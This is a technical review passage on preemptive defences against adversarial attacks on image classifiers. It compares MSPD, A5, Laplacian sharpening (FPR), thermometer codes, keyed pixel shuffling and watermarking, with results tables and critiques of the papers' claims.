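A man-in-the-middle attacker often won't have the target's gradients and will have to use a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues tried one, DeCoWA, on the top CIFAR-10 classifier. Under this attack, accuracy was 87.8% without protection and 93.0% with MSPD. The gain is smaller than under AutoAttack because DeCoWA does less harm to unprotected images.

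Wang and colleagues also tried A5 at a defence budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.7%, slightly below the 74.0% for unprotected images. They attribute this to the small budget, but that can't be the whole explanation, because at the same budget A5 had lowered the certified error by about six points on the classifier it was trained for. A robustifier trained for one classifier probably does little to protect images for a different one.

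### Speed and visible changes

MSPD takes 0.02 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26 seconds for an ImageNet image on an Nvidia A100. That is about 1,700 times faster than the full bi-level search on CIFAR-10 and 146 times faster on ImageNet. It needs 40 gradients instead of about 2,100, and the processor can handle the 20 noisy copies in each step in parallel. MSPD was still 28 times faster when the bi-level search made only two updates.

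A quarter of a second is short enough for uploading a photograph, though a phone would take longer than an A100. The method is still too slow for live video, because even the A100 would process only about four frames per second at ImageNet size.

To test whether people notice the change, Wang and colleagues showed 20 participants 200 altered images, half protected with MSPD and half attacked with PGD at the same budget of 8/255. They left some of these images as they were and edited the rest by sharpening, brightening, compressing or adding contrast, since such editing might make a hidden change visible. Participants judged 6 of the 100 protected images and 20 of the 100 attacked ones to be worse in quality than the originals. Among images with no further editing, they judged 1 of 20 protected images and 3 of 20 attacked ones to be worse.

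The protected images that looked worse tended to have smooth backgrounds, where there is no texture to hide a change, and sharpening made the changes more obvious. MSPD puts most of its changes on edges and complex textures, which explains why people notice them less than an attack of equal size. The two-update bi-level search was slightly less visible than MSPD on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Its CIFAR-10 images scored 0.966, and MSPD's scored 0.962.

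### Sharpening an image without any model

FPR needs no surrogate, label or training. It applies a Laplacian filter, a standard tool for sharpening photographs that exaggerates the difference between each value and its neighbours:

x_r = clip[ x + s · (K ∗ x) ]

Here s is the strength of the sharpening, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. K is a 3-by-3 grid of weights with 8 in the middle and −1 everywhere else. The Laplacian response, K ∗ x, is 8 times each value minus the sum of its eight neighbours in the same colour channel.

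For example, a value of 0.6 among neighbours of 0.5 has a response of 8 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.5 = 0.8. At a strength of 0.10, the filter raises it by 0.08, to 0.68. The neighbours fall to 0.49 if the area around them is flat, so the bright spot stands out more. The filter leaves completely flat areas unchanged.

A change of 0.08 is about 20 levels out of 255, far more than the usual budget of 8/255. Liang and Pun tested strengths up to 0.25, at which the same value would rise by 51 levels. FPR therefore does not follow an ℓ∞ budget, and the size of the change depends on the picture. Liang and Pun argue that a slightly visible effect does no harm because sharpening is meant to make photographs look better. That may be true for holiday photos, but a radiologist might not want software to sharpen a scan.

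Liang and Pun took the idea from earlier findings. Adversarial perturbations consist largely of fine detail, and images protected by the older methods look sharper and have more contrast. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) also found in *OTI* that images are harder to attack when the main object has a strong texture. These findings suggested that the weaknesses shared by different classifiers might be related to edges and texture.

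To test this, they used a version of PGD with momentum to attack each image separately on up to ten classifiers, then averaged the perturbations. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each classifier and leaves what the classifiers have in common. They then computed the cosine similarity between the averaged perturbation and the image's Laplacian response.

The cosine similarity was close to zero for a single classifier or after only a few steps of the attack. With ten classifiers and 1,000 steps, its magnitude reached about 0.2. For the 20% of values with the strongest response, it came close to 0.3. Each image contains 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that dimension would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003 in magnitude.

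The paper is inconsistent about the sign. The similarity is negative in the abstract but rises to about 0.2, with no minus sign, in the description of the experiment. Only a negative value fits the method, because it means that attacks tend to soften edges and fine detail, so sharpening pushes the image in the opposite direction.

Liang and Pun call the Laplacian response a critical component of the shared weakness, which somewhat overstates its role. Its cosine with the averaged perturbation is 0.2, so it accounts for only about 4% of the perturbation's squared length (0.2² = 0.04). The two are correlated, but sharpening may work partly for another reason, perhaps because stronger textures make the object easier to recognise.

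### How well sharpening works

Liang and Pun tested FPR only against transfer attacks, mostly on classifiers without adversarial training. Sharpening lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points when the attacker used one surrogate and 14.7 points when the attacker combined several. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give, succeeded 10.7% of the time without sharpening and 4.1% with it. Adversarially trained classifiers had less to gain, and the success rate against them fell from 12.1% to 10.3%.

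The gains on ordinary classifiers appear to be for a sharpening strength of 0.25, the highest tested. Sharpening at that level slightly lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Average accuracy across 18 classifiers was 95.0% without sharpening, 94.8% at a strength of 0.10 and 93.4% at 0.25. Strongly sharpened images look less like the ones the classifiers learned from.

These gains are not comparable with MSPD's. Wang and colleagues mostly tested against attackers who had the target classifier's gradients, and they set a fixed limit on how much the sender could change an image. An ordinary classifier has almost no robust accuracy against such an attacker, and sharpening probably wouldn't change that. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same classifiers against the same transfer attacks, with equally visible changes.

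FPR helped less on tasks other than classification. On MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, FPR raised the average precision of six object detectors under attack from 21.5% to 26.0%. For semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, the gain on street scenes was only about two points. Liang and Pun say the gains were smaller because the attacks they used on these tasks transferred less well, and sharpening helps most against attacks that transfer well.

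The filter's main advantage is that it needs little computation. It takes nine multiplications per value, or about 56 million for a full-HD frame, compared with roughly 230 billion for the CIFAR-10 robustifier from A5 on a frame of that size. An ordinary processor can run the filter fast enough for live video, and a camera maker could easily build it in. Many cameras already sharpen their pictures, so some photographs may have a little of this protection.

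Photo sites and messaging apps often compress images, which could remove a small protective change. Liang and Pun tested JPEG compression at quality 70 and at quality 40, a fairly low setting. The protection became slightly weaker but still helped. They seem to have compressed the images after the attack, whereas an app that compresses a photo before upload would do so between the protection and the attack. MSPD's changes also survived JPEG compression at quality 50.

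A sender can also prepare for such processing. *VETO* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against AI editing, averages the gradients from several transformed copies of an image, much as MSPD does with noisy copies. MSPD could include compressed copies in the same average. According to *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025), existing methods usually pick transformations at random from a fixed list, even though some are more useful than others.

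### Faces, and protection meant to make a model fail

Few other methods from 2025 and 2026 try to keep a classifier's output correct. Wang and colleagues list one, SGSD, which strengthens face photographs at the source against adversarial attacks. It takes less than two seconds per image, but they do not count it among the methods that work for unseen models.

Most recent work on altering images before release has the opposite aim of making a face-recognition system, deepfake generator or image editor fail. These methods must also work on models their users have never seen, and some do so quite well. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 87% in hiding people from six face-recognition models.

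This is only weak evidence that protecting a correct answer will transfer equally well. To hide a face, the sender has to find just one change that misleads the unseen model. Preemptive robustification is much harder because it has to hold against every change an attacker might choose.

Some of the face methods target a step that different models share. Face-swapping programs must extract the person's identity from a source photograph, so *NullSwap* hides the identity in that photograph and needs no face-swapping model during training. *DeepProtect* also obstructs this step, by blending identities, and tries to lower the quality of the resulting fake. FPR similarly targets a weakness that many classifiers share.

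Others query the unknown model. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, estimate the gradient of a deepfake generator M from its outputs for two slightly different images:

∇M(x) ≈ [ M(x + δ) − M(x − δ) ] / 2δ

A sender could use the same method on a photo site that shows its labels and confidence scores, but would need many queries, each of which would send the site an unprotected image.

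Li and colleagues also object to fixed ℓ∞ budgets, because limiting the change to each value restricts it where it would be most effective and allows needless noise where it does little. Their method adds the perturbation gradually while a diffusion model refines the image, so the change can be larger in the parts of a face that matter most. MSPD uses a fixed ℓ∞ budget, while FPR already makes its largest changes at edges. A preemptive defence that limited visible damage instead of the change to each value might do better than either.

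With any method, the sender has to choose a perturbation before knowing which models will process the image. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) makes this point about image editing, where someone who downloads a protected picture can switch to a different editor. Protection may still work after a small change of model. The protection from *VETO*, computed on one version of the image editor FLUX.2, also worked on several adapted versions and on a smaller model from the same family. A photo site may also replace its classifier years after the upload. The sender could then protect the photograph again for the new model, but only if they had kept the original, which Moon and colleagues assume the sender has thrown away.

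## What the defence depends on: a correct first guess and a partly robust classifier

A defensive perturbation makes one particular answer harder for an attacker to change, so the sender's program needs the correct answer to protect, and usually it has only a guess. The target classifier must also already have some resistance to attack, because the perturbation can strengthen that resistance but rarely creates it.

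### Where the label comes from

The methods get the label in different ways:

| Method | Label used to protect an image |
|---|---|
| Bi-level search | The target classifier's prediction for the original image |
| MSPD | The prediction of a separate, accurate classifier |
| A5/O, A5/P and A5/PC | The true label |
| A5/R and A5/RC | None, though training the robustifier takes true labels |
| FPR | None |

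The bi-level search cannot correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the search looks for a nearby image that the classifier will still label "cat" after an attack, which makes the wrong answer harder to change.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier that Moon and colleagues used was right on 86.72% of the original images and the same percentage of the protected ones. PGD lowered its accuracy on the protected images only to 86.23%, so the first guess was the main limit on accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the classifier got 18.3% of the protected images wrong, and 13.3 percentage points of that error were mistakes it made without any attack. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget, such mistakes made up about 44 of the 53 percentage points of error. A better first guess could therefore have helped more than a stronger search.

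### How far the target follows the sender's guess

MSPD gets its better guess from a second classifier. This classifier can be an ordinary network with no robustness, because it processes only the original image on the sender's device, where the attacker can't reach it.

In *Towards Efficient Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, an early version of the MSPD paper, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the labels matter. They protected CIFAR-10 images using the same surrogate and the same 100-step search, changing only the labels. The target was a robust classifier that labelled 93.5% of the original images correctly.

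| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Target's clean accuracy | Target's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 97.2% | 83.1% |
| ResNeXt, an ordinary classifier | 95.9% | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| The robust classifier used for the bi-level search | 89.1% | 91.9% | 81.0% |

With the least accurate labels, the target did worse on unattacked images than it had without protection. With true labels, its error rate fell from 6.5% to 2.8%. The target never received the labels, so the perturbation must have conveyed what the sender knew about each image.

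Changing the surrogate made much less difference. Wang and colleagues tried three surrogates on another robust target, all with labels from ResNeXt. The surrogates' own clean accuracy ranged from 88.1% to 93.5%, but the target's stayed between 95.2% and 95.4%, just below the accuracy of the labels.

In the 2026 revision of the paper, too, each target's accuracy moved towards that of the classifier that supplied the labels. MSPD raised the clean accuracy of a strong target from 93.9% to 95.9%, and that of a weaker one from 84.1% to 91.6%. The bi-level search, whose labels were less accurate, lowered the strong target's accuracy to 92.4% and raised the weaker one's to 87.3%.

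Wang and colleagues present the higher clean accuracy as an advantage over defences that lower it. It does help people whose photographs get the right tag, but it doesn't mean that the target has become better at recognising objects, since part of its answer now comes from a more accurate classifier on the sender's side.

A5/RC probably does something similar, though the evidence is less direct. On CIFAR-10, Frosio and Kautz report that it lowered the error on unattacked images from 54.60% to 35.26%, with a defence budget of 32/255. With the same joint training but a defence budget of zero, the error was 50.24%. About 15 points of the 19-point reduction therefore depended on changing the image.

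Some of this may not come from hints about the class. The robustifier also increases contrast and saturation, which could make an object easier to identify even if the robustifier can't identify it. A5/R, which keeps the classifier fixed, lowered the error only to 50.91% at the same defence budget. The larger drop with A5/RC suggests that, in joint training, the robustifier learns to add signals specific to the pair and the classifier learns to recognise them.

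### A label hidden in the pixels

An invented example shows how a label could get past an attacker in this way. The sender and receiver agree on a random pattern of 3,072 numbers, each +1 or −1, with one for every value in a CIFAR-sized image. The sender adds 16/255 times the pattern to the image to signal "dog" and subtracts it to signal "cat". The receiver subtracts 0.5 from every value in the image, multiplies each result by the matching number in the pattern and adds up the products, taking a positive total to mean "dog".

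For a dog, the pattern contributes

3,072 × 16/255 ≈ 193

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 who knows the pattern can subtract at most half of this, which leaves about 96. The photograph itself also affects the total, but its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. If the centred values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the photograph typically adds or subtracts about

0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14

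The signal that survives the attack is about seven times as large as this noise, so the receiver would almost never get the label wrong. (The example ignores clipping, which would weaken the pattern in very dark or very bright areas.)

This receiver has excellent robust accuracy even though it cannot recognise a dog. If the sender's program misclassifies a cat as a dog and adds the pattern, the receiver will output "dog" just as reliably.

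The trick depends on the sender having the larger budget. With equal budgets, the attacker could cancel the pattern completely and leave only the noise. The best CIFAR-10 results for A5 therefore call for caution, because the defence budget was four times the attack budget. So do the class-specific patterns that Frosio and Kautz saw on TinyImageNet.

MSPD had the same budget as the attacker in its main tests, so a simple code like this one can't explain its robust accuracy. The code could explain part of the rise in clean accuracy, since that test has no attacker trying to cancel the perturbation.

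### Why not send the label itself?

A sender who has an accurate classifier could attach the label "dog" to the photograph. This looks like the better option on the figures above, because the classifier that supplied labels for MSPD was right on about 96% of CIFAR-10 images, while the strongest target was right on 86.3% of protected images under AutoAttack. The sender would need to sign the label, since an attacker could change plain text even more easily than a photograph, but a sender who can sign the label can also sign the photograph.

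One reply is that many receivers would ignore the label. A photo site runs its own tagging software, and a user can't make it accept a tag from a program on their phone. Wang and colleagues designed their method to work without a matching module at the receiving end, and A5/R also doesn't change the existing classifier. The reply is a good reason to protect the image when the receiver's software is old or belongs to someone else. It doesn't apply to A5/RC, which replaces the receiver's classifier.

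A receiver may need more from an image than a single label. It might search for faces, read the text on a sign or sort animals by breed. The protected image still contains this information, but the protection may not extend to it. MSPD makes it harder to change "dog" into one of its models' other classes, but does nothing to protect the breed. Liang and Pun criticise earlier methods for depending on surrogates trained for one task. FPR avoids this because it uses no surrogate.

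Some senders lack the computing power to make a good guess. A cheap camera might have room for a three-layer robustifier but not for an accurate classifier. It could make the image harder to attack and leave recognition to a larger model elsewhere. A5/R and FPR suit such a camera, but MSPD doesn't because it requires the sender to run an accurate classifier and compute gradients on a surrogate.

A protected image from a stranger deserves as much suspicion as a label from one. If the sender deliberately gives the program a wrong label, the program will try to make the target classifier give that wrong answer and keep giving it. Someone could use this to get a banned picture past a site's filter, though none of the papers tests this.

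### Ordinary classifiers remain easy to attack

A correct first guess helps little if the target classifier has no robustness. Frosio and Kautz tested this with five MNIST classifiers, one trained ordinarily and four with certified training at different attack budgets. The table gives the certified error when the attack and defence budgets were both 0.3.

| Budget in the classifier's original training | Classifier alone | A5/R | A5/RC |
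|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 100% | 100% | 88.66% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 1.38% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.36% |
| 0.3 | 9.98% | 1.99% | 1.59% |
| 0.4 | 7.68% | 2.88% | 1.90% |

A certified error of 100% doesn't prove that every image is vulnerable, because the bounds on an ordinary network are very loose. Here, though, AutoAttack broke the ordinary classifier on every digit, with or without A5/R. Against a weaker attack of 0.1, A5/R lowered the error under AutoAttack from 89.02% to 75.69%, but only with a defence budget of 0.4. Frosio and Kautz note that A5/O reduced the worst-case loss on the ordinary classifier, but not by enough to change the predicted class.

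Joint training didn't fix the ordinary classifier either. Its error of 88.66% is almost exactly what a network gets by calling every digit a 1, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s. An attacker can't change the answer of a network that always gives the same one, so training can end at this useless solution when it doesn't find a better one.

A5/RC worked even when the classifier started with only a little robustness. The classifier trained at 0.1 had no certified protection against attacks of 0.3, but after joint training its certified error was 1.38%, slightly lower than that of the classifier trained at 0.3. Frosio and Kautz suggest that the classifier trained at 0.1 did well because it began with higher clean accuracy. The sender also needed a large enough defence budget, since with budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, joint training from this starting point collapsed to the same constant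 answer.

If the receiver keeps its existing classifier, partial robustness is less useful, at least for certification. A5/R certified nothing at 0.3 on the classifiers trained at 0.1 and 0.2. Empirical defences depend less on how robust the classifier is. In the MSPD tests, protection helped all ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, although their robustness varied widely.

MSPD did very little for ordinary classifiers. Robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 0.4% on one target and from 2.5% to 4.0% on another. When Wang and colleagues used the target itself as the surrogate, robust accuracy still reached only 0.6% and 4.3%. This rules out poor transfer between models as the main cause, because the sender had the target's exact gradients in that test.

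### Why a linear classifier is different

The toy linear classifiers were not trained for robustness, yet a sender with the same budget as the attacker could protect every image they classified correctly. The classifiers' scores rise steadily in one direction, so the attacker can at most undo the sender's change.

The score of an ordinary network can rise and fall over very short distances. For an invented example with a single input value x between 0 and 1, suppose the score for "dog" is

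0.3 + sin(20x)

and a negative score means "cat". The score drops below zero roughly every 0.3 along the line. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reach one of these dips from any starting point, so there is no safe place for the sender to move the image. A larger defence budget wouldn't help.

Robust training smooths the score out. Suppose it becomes

0.3 + sin(4x)

which stays positive until x reaches about 0.86. An input of 0.8 is still vulnerable, because the attacker can raise it to 1. But if the sender first lowers it to 0.6, the attacker can only get it back to 0.8, and the answer remains "dog".

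Frosio and Kautz describe the same effect in terms of valleys. Certified training makes the valley around each class wide enough to hold an image and every attack on it, and A5 moves the image towards the middle. In Moon and colleagues' terms, an ordinary network has almost no robust region within the sender's reach. All the networks they tested had some robustness from training or randomised smoothing.

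How smooth the score needs to be depends on the attack. FPR helped ordinary classifiers in its tests because those tests used only transfer attacks. An attacker without the target's gradients can't aim for the nearest dip in the score and has to rely on weaknesses the target shares with other models. Moving the image slightly away from those weaknesses can be enough to protect it.

This limits one of the main attractions of preemptive robustification, which is that the classifier's owner doesn't have to cooperate at the time of upload. If the attacker might have the classifier's gradients, the owner must usually have made it robust beforehand. A person posting a photograph can't easily find out whether a site has done this. Robust training also lowers clean accuracy by several points, which gives the site a reason to avoid it. Protection like MSPD's can recover some of that accuracy, but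 only for users who protect their images.

### Adding protection to other defences

MSPD relies on adversarial training. Under PGD, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 77.1% to 88.1%. FPR produced a smaller gain, but its tests used transfer attacks, which left such classifiers much less room to improve.

Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Wang and colleagues report that adding MSPD to this defence raised accuracy under attack from 87.5% to 93.3%. The same purifier in front of a robust classifier scored only 76.5%, so the higher figures seem to come from a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. If so, the robustness that MSPD needs can come from another part of the receiver's system, not only from the classifier's training.

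Fast Preemption, the early version of MSPD, also tested the combination on ImageNet, with a robust Swin-L classifier, AutoAttack and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Defences | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L alone | 93.0% | 67.0% | none |
| Swin-L and purification | 88.8% | 73.7% | 1.2 s |
| Swin-L and Fast Preemption | 95.1% | 77.1% | 1.3 s |
| All three | 93.3% | 82.9% | 2.5 s |

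Purification alone added 6.7 points of robust accuracy and Fast Preemption alone added 10.1. Together they added 15.9, nearly the sum, so they must prevent mostly different errors. Protecting the images first also made up for the accuracy lost to purification, and on unattacked images the full combination was slightly more accurate than Swin-L alone.

The purification results are less reliable than those for adversarial training because attackers have often broken purification defences. If a purifier fails, its classifier has only its own robustness. With an ordinary classifier, MSPD would then have almost no robustness to build on.

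## Encoding the input: coarser values, secret keys and watermarks

The methods described so far move an image to a point where attacks tend to fail. Other defences change how the image is encoded, by rounding its values, scrambling them with a secret key or adding a hidden mark. Frosio and Kautz list several of these as earlier defences against man-in-the-middle attackers, and judge their protection partial and uncertified. Most are not preemptive, because they change the image only at the receiving end, after any attack.

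### Thermometer codes

Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, position k in the row is 1 if the value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.66 is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so it becomes

0.66 → 1111110000

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move this value anywhere between 0.63 and 0.69 without changing the code. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of 0.72 and 0.75, which share a code. But 0.72 is so close to a threshold that the attacker can lower it to 0.69, which changes the seventh 1 to a 0. If the values in an image are evenly spread, more than half of them are close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change their codes.

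Rounding alone therefore doesn't weaken an attack on average. Lowering every value by 0.031 takes roughly 30% of them below a threshold, and each of those drops by a full 0.1, so the average drop is still about 0.03. Rounding would give the toy classifier with 3,072 inputs almost no protection. Buckman and colleagues hoped the code would do more, because it gives the network a separate input for each level. This lets the network respond to brightness less linearly, and near-linear behaviour lets many small changes add up.

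The code also prevents PGD from computing a useful gradient, because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the code unchanged. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed LS-PGA, an attack for coded inputs, and trained their classifier to resist it. They reported 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier result.

The classifier takes the code as its input, so the encoding happens at the receiver and the sender has no part in it.

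### A smooth substitute for the steps

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of this apparent robustness was due to a weak attack. The original results already contained a clue, because attacks computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to the classifier, left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, so LS-PGA must have missed some effective attacks.

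Their own attack runs the real classifier, steps included, to get its answer and its loss. Only when it computes the gradient does it replace each step with a ramp:

ramp_k(x) = min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 )

The ramp is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. Rounding it up to a whole number gives the real code. (The paper rounds it down, which would turn every position into a zero.) For the value 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1, so the attacker gets a usable signal about whether to raise or lower the value. The signal is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Using the ramp to compute the classifier's answer as well made the attack many times less effective on thermometer codes, presumably because it then targeted a different classifier from the one in use.

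| CIFAR-10, ε_A = 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer code, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the code kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding the code had made the classifier worse. The classifier trained with the code had learned to resist LS-PGA but few other attacks.

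Athalye and colleagues used an even simpler substitute to break two other ways of coarsening an image, JPEG compression and storing each value in fewer bits. They ignored the coarsening when computing the gradient, since its output is close to its input.

### Hiding the encoding from the attacker

Rakin, He and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Pre-Processing*, responded by keeping the encoding secret. Their layer sits directly in front of the classifier, so it too acts only at the receiver. It processes an image in four steps:

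1. The function tanh compresses bright values more than dark ones.
2. Normalisation gives each batch of images a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Quantisation rounds every value to one of 15 levels.
4. A thermometer code turns the level into ones and zeros.

On CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced clean accuracy so much that they left it out. Without it, an input of 0.66 becomes tanh(0.66) = 0.578. If the 15 levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, this is above 8/15 but below 9/15, so the code is eight ones followed by seven zeros. An attack that changes the input by up to 8/255 can move the result only to between 0.557 and 0.599, which leaves the code unchanged. If the input were 0.68, the same attack could push the result above 9/15 and change the code.

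With adversarial training, this version scored 86.61% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6% for a plain thermometer code. The attack was again LS-PGA, and two of the paper's results show that it was too weak. A version with normalisation instead of tanh classified 53.61% of unattacked images correctly but 75% of attacked ones, so the attack raised its accuracy. On MNIST, the defence kept 97.88% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey and so make the digits impossible to tell apart.

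The secrecy is also doubtful. Rakin and colleagues would build the layer into a chip whose function depends on a key and can't be worked out from its layout. But they assume the attacker can see the training images both before and after the layer. Because tanh and rounding treat each value separately, the attacker could use those pairs to list the output for each of the 256 possible values, then use the list in place of the layer to compute an attack.

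Coarsening input values is still used as a filter that takes little compute. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such filters in front of an AI agent that picks products on shopping pages. The attacker didn't know about the filter but could change values by up to 64/255, and had prepared the perturbation to survive compression and resizing. Among filter settings that reduced clean accuracy no more than a diffusion purifier did, JPEG compression, fewer bits and added noise each gave at most 40.0% robust accuracy, compared with 85.0% for the purifier. In earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG reduced an attack's success rate on one model from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an attacker who allowed for the compression raised it again to 53.3%.

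### Rounding before the attack as well

Rounding becomes far more powerful if the sender does it too, though none of these papers tests that. Suppose the sender rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 possible values from 0 to 255. No value moves by more than eight levels, so the change fits within a defence budget of 8/255. An attacker with the same budget can then move each value by eight levels at most. If the receiver rounds to the nearest multiple of 17 again, it recovers exactly what the sender sent:

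120 → 119 (sender) → 127 (attacker) → 119 (receiver)

No attack within the budget has any effect, even if the attacker knows the scheme and the classifier has no robustness. The classifier only has to handle images with 16 levels per colour, which look slightly banded in smooth areas such as sky.

The scheme fails just outside the budget. If the attacker raises a value of 119 by nine levels instead of eight, it becomes 128, which the receiver rounds to 136, an error of 17 levels. Ordinary JPEG compression in transit could cause the same mistakes. A man in the middle need not stay within 8/255, a limit researchers chose to make results comparable. A perfect score at that budget can therefore be very weak evidence of robustness when the sender and receiver cooperate, as they also do in A5/RC.

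### Shuffling pixels with a secret key

A defender can publish the method and keep only a key secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed placing a keyed transformation in front of the classifier and training the classifier on transformed images. An attacker without the key may then have the classifier's weights and still not know how a change to the original image will affect its output.

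Shuffling all the pixels of an image destroys the shapes that a classifier needs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) measured clean accuracy of only 65.16% on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet for an earlier method of this kind. They kept the shapes by dividing the image into small blocks that stay in place and scrambling the values inside every block in the same way. They preferred blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which contain 48 values across three colours.

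They tried three transformations. The table applies each to an invented block of four values. FFX is a cipher that turns numbers into other numbers, here from 0 to 999. The two encrypted values in the table are made up.

| Transformation | What the key decides | Block |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 120, 122, 60, 61 |
| Pixel shuffling | The values move to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2 | 122, 61, 120, 60 |
| Bit flipping | Subtract the second and third values from 255 | 120, 133, 195, 61 |
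| FFX encryption | Encrypt the second and third values | 120, 407, 915, 61 |

Afterwards the program rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and passes the image to the classifier.

In the main tests, the attacker had the weights and knew the method, but had to run PGD with their own key. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier got wrong after the attack, at a budget of 8/255.

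| 4-by-4 blocks | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.45% | 100% | 73.70% | 100% |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 72.41% | 5.69% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 72.63% | 6.56% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 72.18% | 3.77% |

With FFX encryption, accuracy under PGD was 91.48% on CIFAR-10. AprilPyone and Kiya compare this with 46.44% for an adversarially trained classifier and conclude that their defense is better. The comparison is uneven because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained classifier but didn't have the FFX key.

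### Guessing, stealing or bypassing the key

AprilPyone and Kiya also tested an attacker who searches for the key. The attacker starts with a random guess, swaps two entries, runs the classifier on a batch of 128 images and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. After up to ten rounds of swaps, the attacker runs PGD with the resulting key. The attack succeeded on 77.76% of images against bit flipping, but on only 3.70% against pixel shuffling and 3.27% against FFX encryption. With bit flipping, a partly correct key presumably raises accuracy, so the attacker can see that the search is working.

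The number of possible keys depends on the block size. Bit flipping and FFX encryption transform exactly half of the values in a block, so for 48 values there are

48! / (24! · 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³

possible keys. A block of 2 by 2 pixels has 12 values and only 924 keys. FFX encryption with these small blocks had the highest accuracy under PGD, 93.01%, but an attacker with the weights could simply try all 924. The published key search covers only the larger blocks.

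None of the listed attacks uses the correct key, but one that did would probably defeat two of the methods, shuffling and bit flipping. Shuffling only moves a perturbation to other positions, and bit flipping only reverses some of its signs, so an attacker with the key can compute a perturbation for the transformed image and convert it into one of exactly the same size for the original. The classifier has had only ordinary training, so its accuracy would probably fall to around zero. The owner would then have to retrain it with a new key.

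An attacker may not need the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) describes an attack that trains a substitute for the secret transformation. The attacker puts the substitute in front of the defended classifier and computes perturbations through both. The paper reports that this attack defeated an earlier key-based defence.

All of these defences transform the image at the receiver. Moving the transformation to the sender would weaken them, because the man in the middle would then see the scrambled image. If they had the classifier's weights, they could attack that image directly, since it is what the classifier takes as input. They could also recover the key if they could get an image of their own scrambled, because one block of 48 different values would reveal the whole shuffle. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography* concedes that an attacker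 who sees the output of the transformation can easily find the key or train a replacement.

More recent work on other uses of keyed scrambling supports the same conclusion. *Tilewise Domain-Separated Selective Encryption for Remote Sensing Imagery under Chosen-Plaintext Attacks* (2026) shows that an attacker who can choose images to encrypt can break a baseline that reuses one key across an image's tiles. The paper instead derives a separate key for each tile. A classifier could hardly learn from blocks scrambled this way, because they would no longer share a pattern.

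Two papers apply secret rearrangements to a network's weights rather than to images. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) recovered more than 85% of a key with 2⁷⁶⁸ possible values by working on one block at a time, and restored the network to within 2% of its original performance. A huge number of possible keys gives little protection if an attacker can test parts of a guess separately. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a scheme with over 10⁸⁹ possible orderings for a layer with 64 channels, but presents the key as a way to make attacks harder, not as cryptography.

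Keyed shuffling by the sender can help against eavesdroppers. In *Shuffling for Semantic Secrecy* (2025), an eavesdropper reconstructed images less well when the sender shuffled both rows and columns than when the sender shuffled only one. But an attacker who only wants to cause a wrong label may not need to read the images.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that one program, the embedder, adds to an image and another, the detector, looks for later. In *Watermarking-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a watermarking system into an ordinary classifier. The mark does not depend on the image, and the attacker cannot reproduce it. Attackers therefore have to build their surrogate model without the mark, so their perturbations are fitted to a different model from the one they are attacking. The group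 tested several watermarking algorithms against four attacks and reported that the defence worked without reducing accuracy on clean data.

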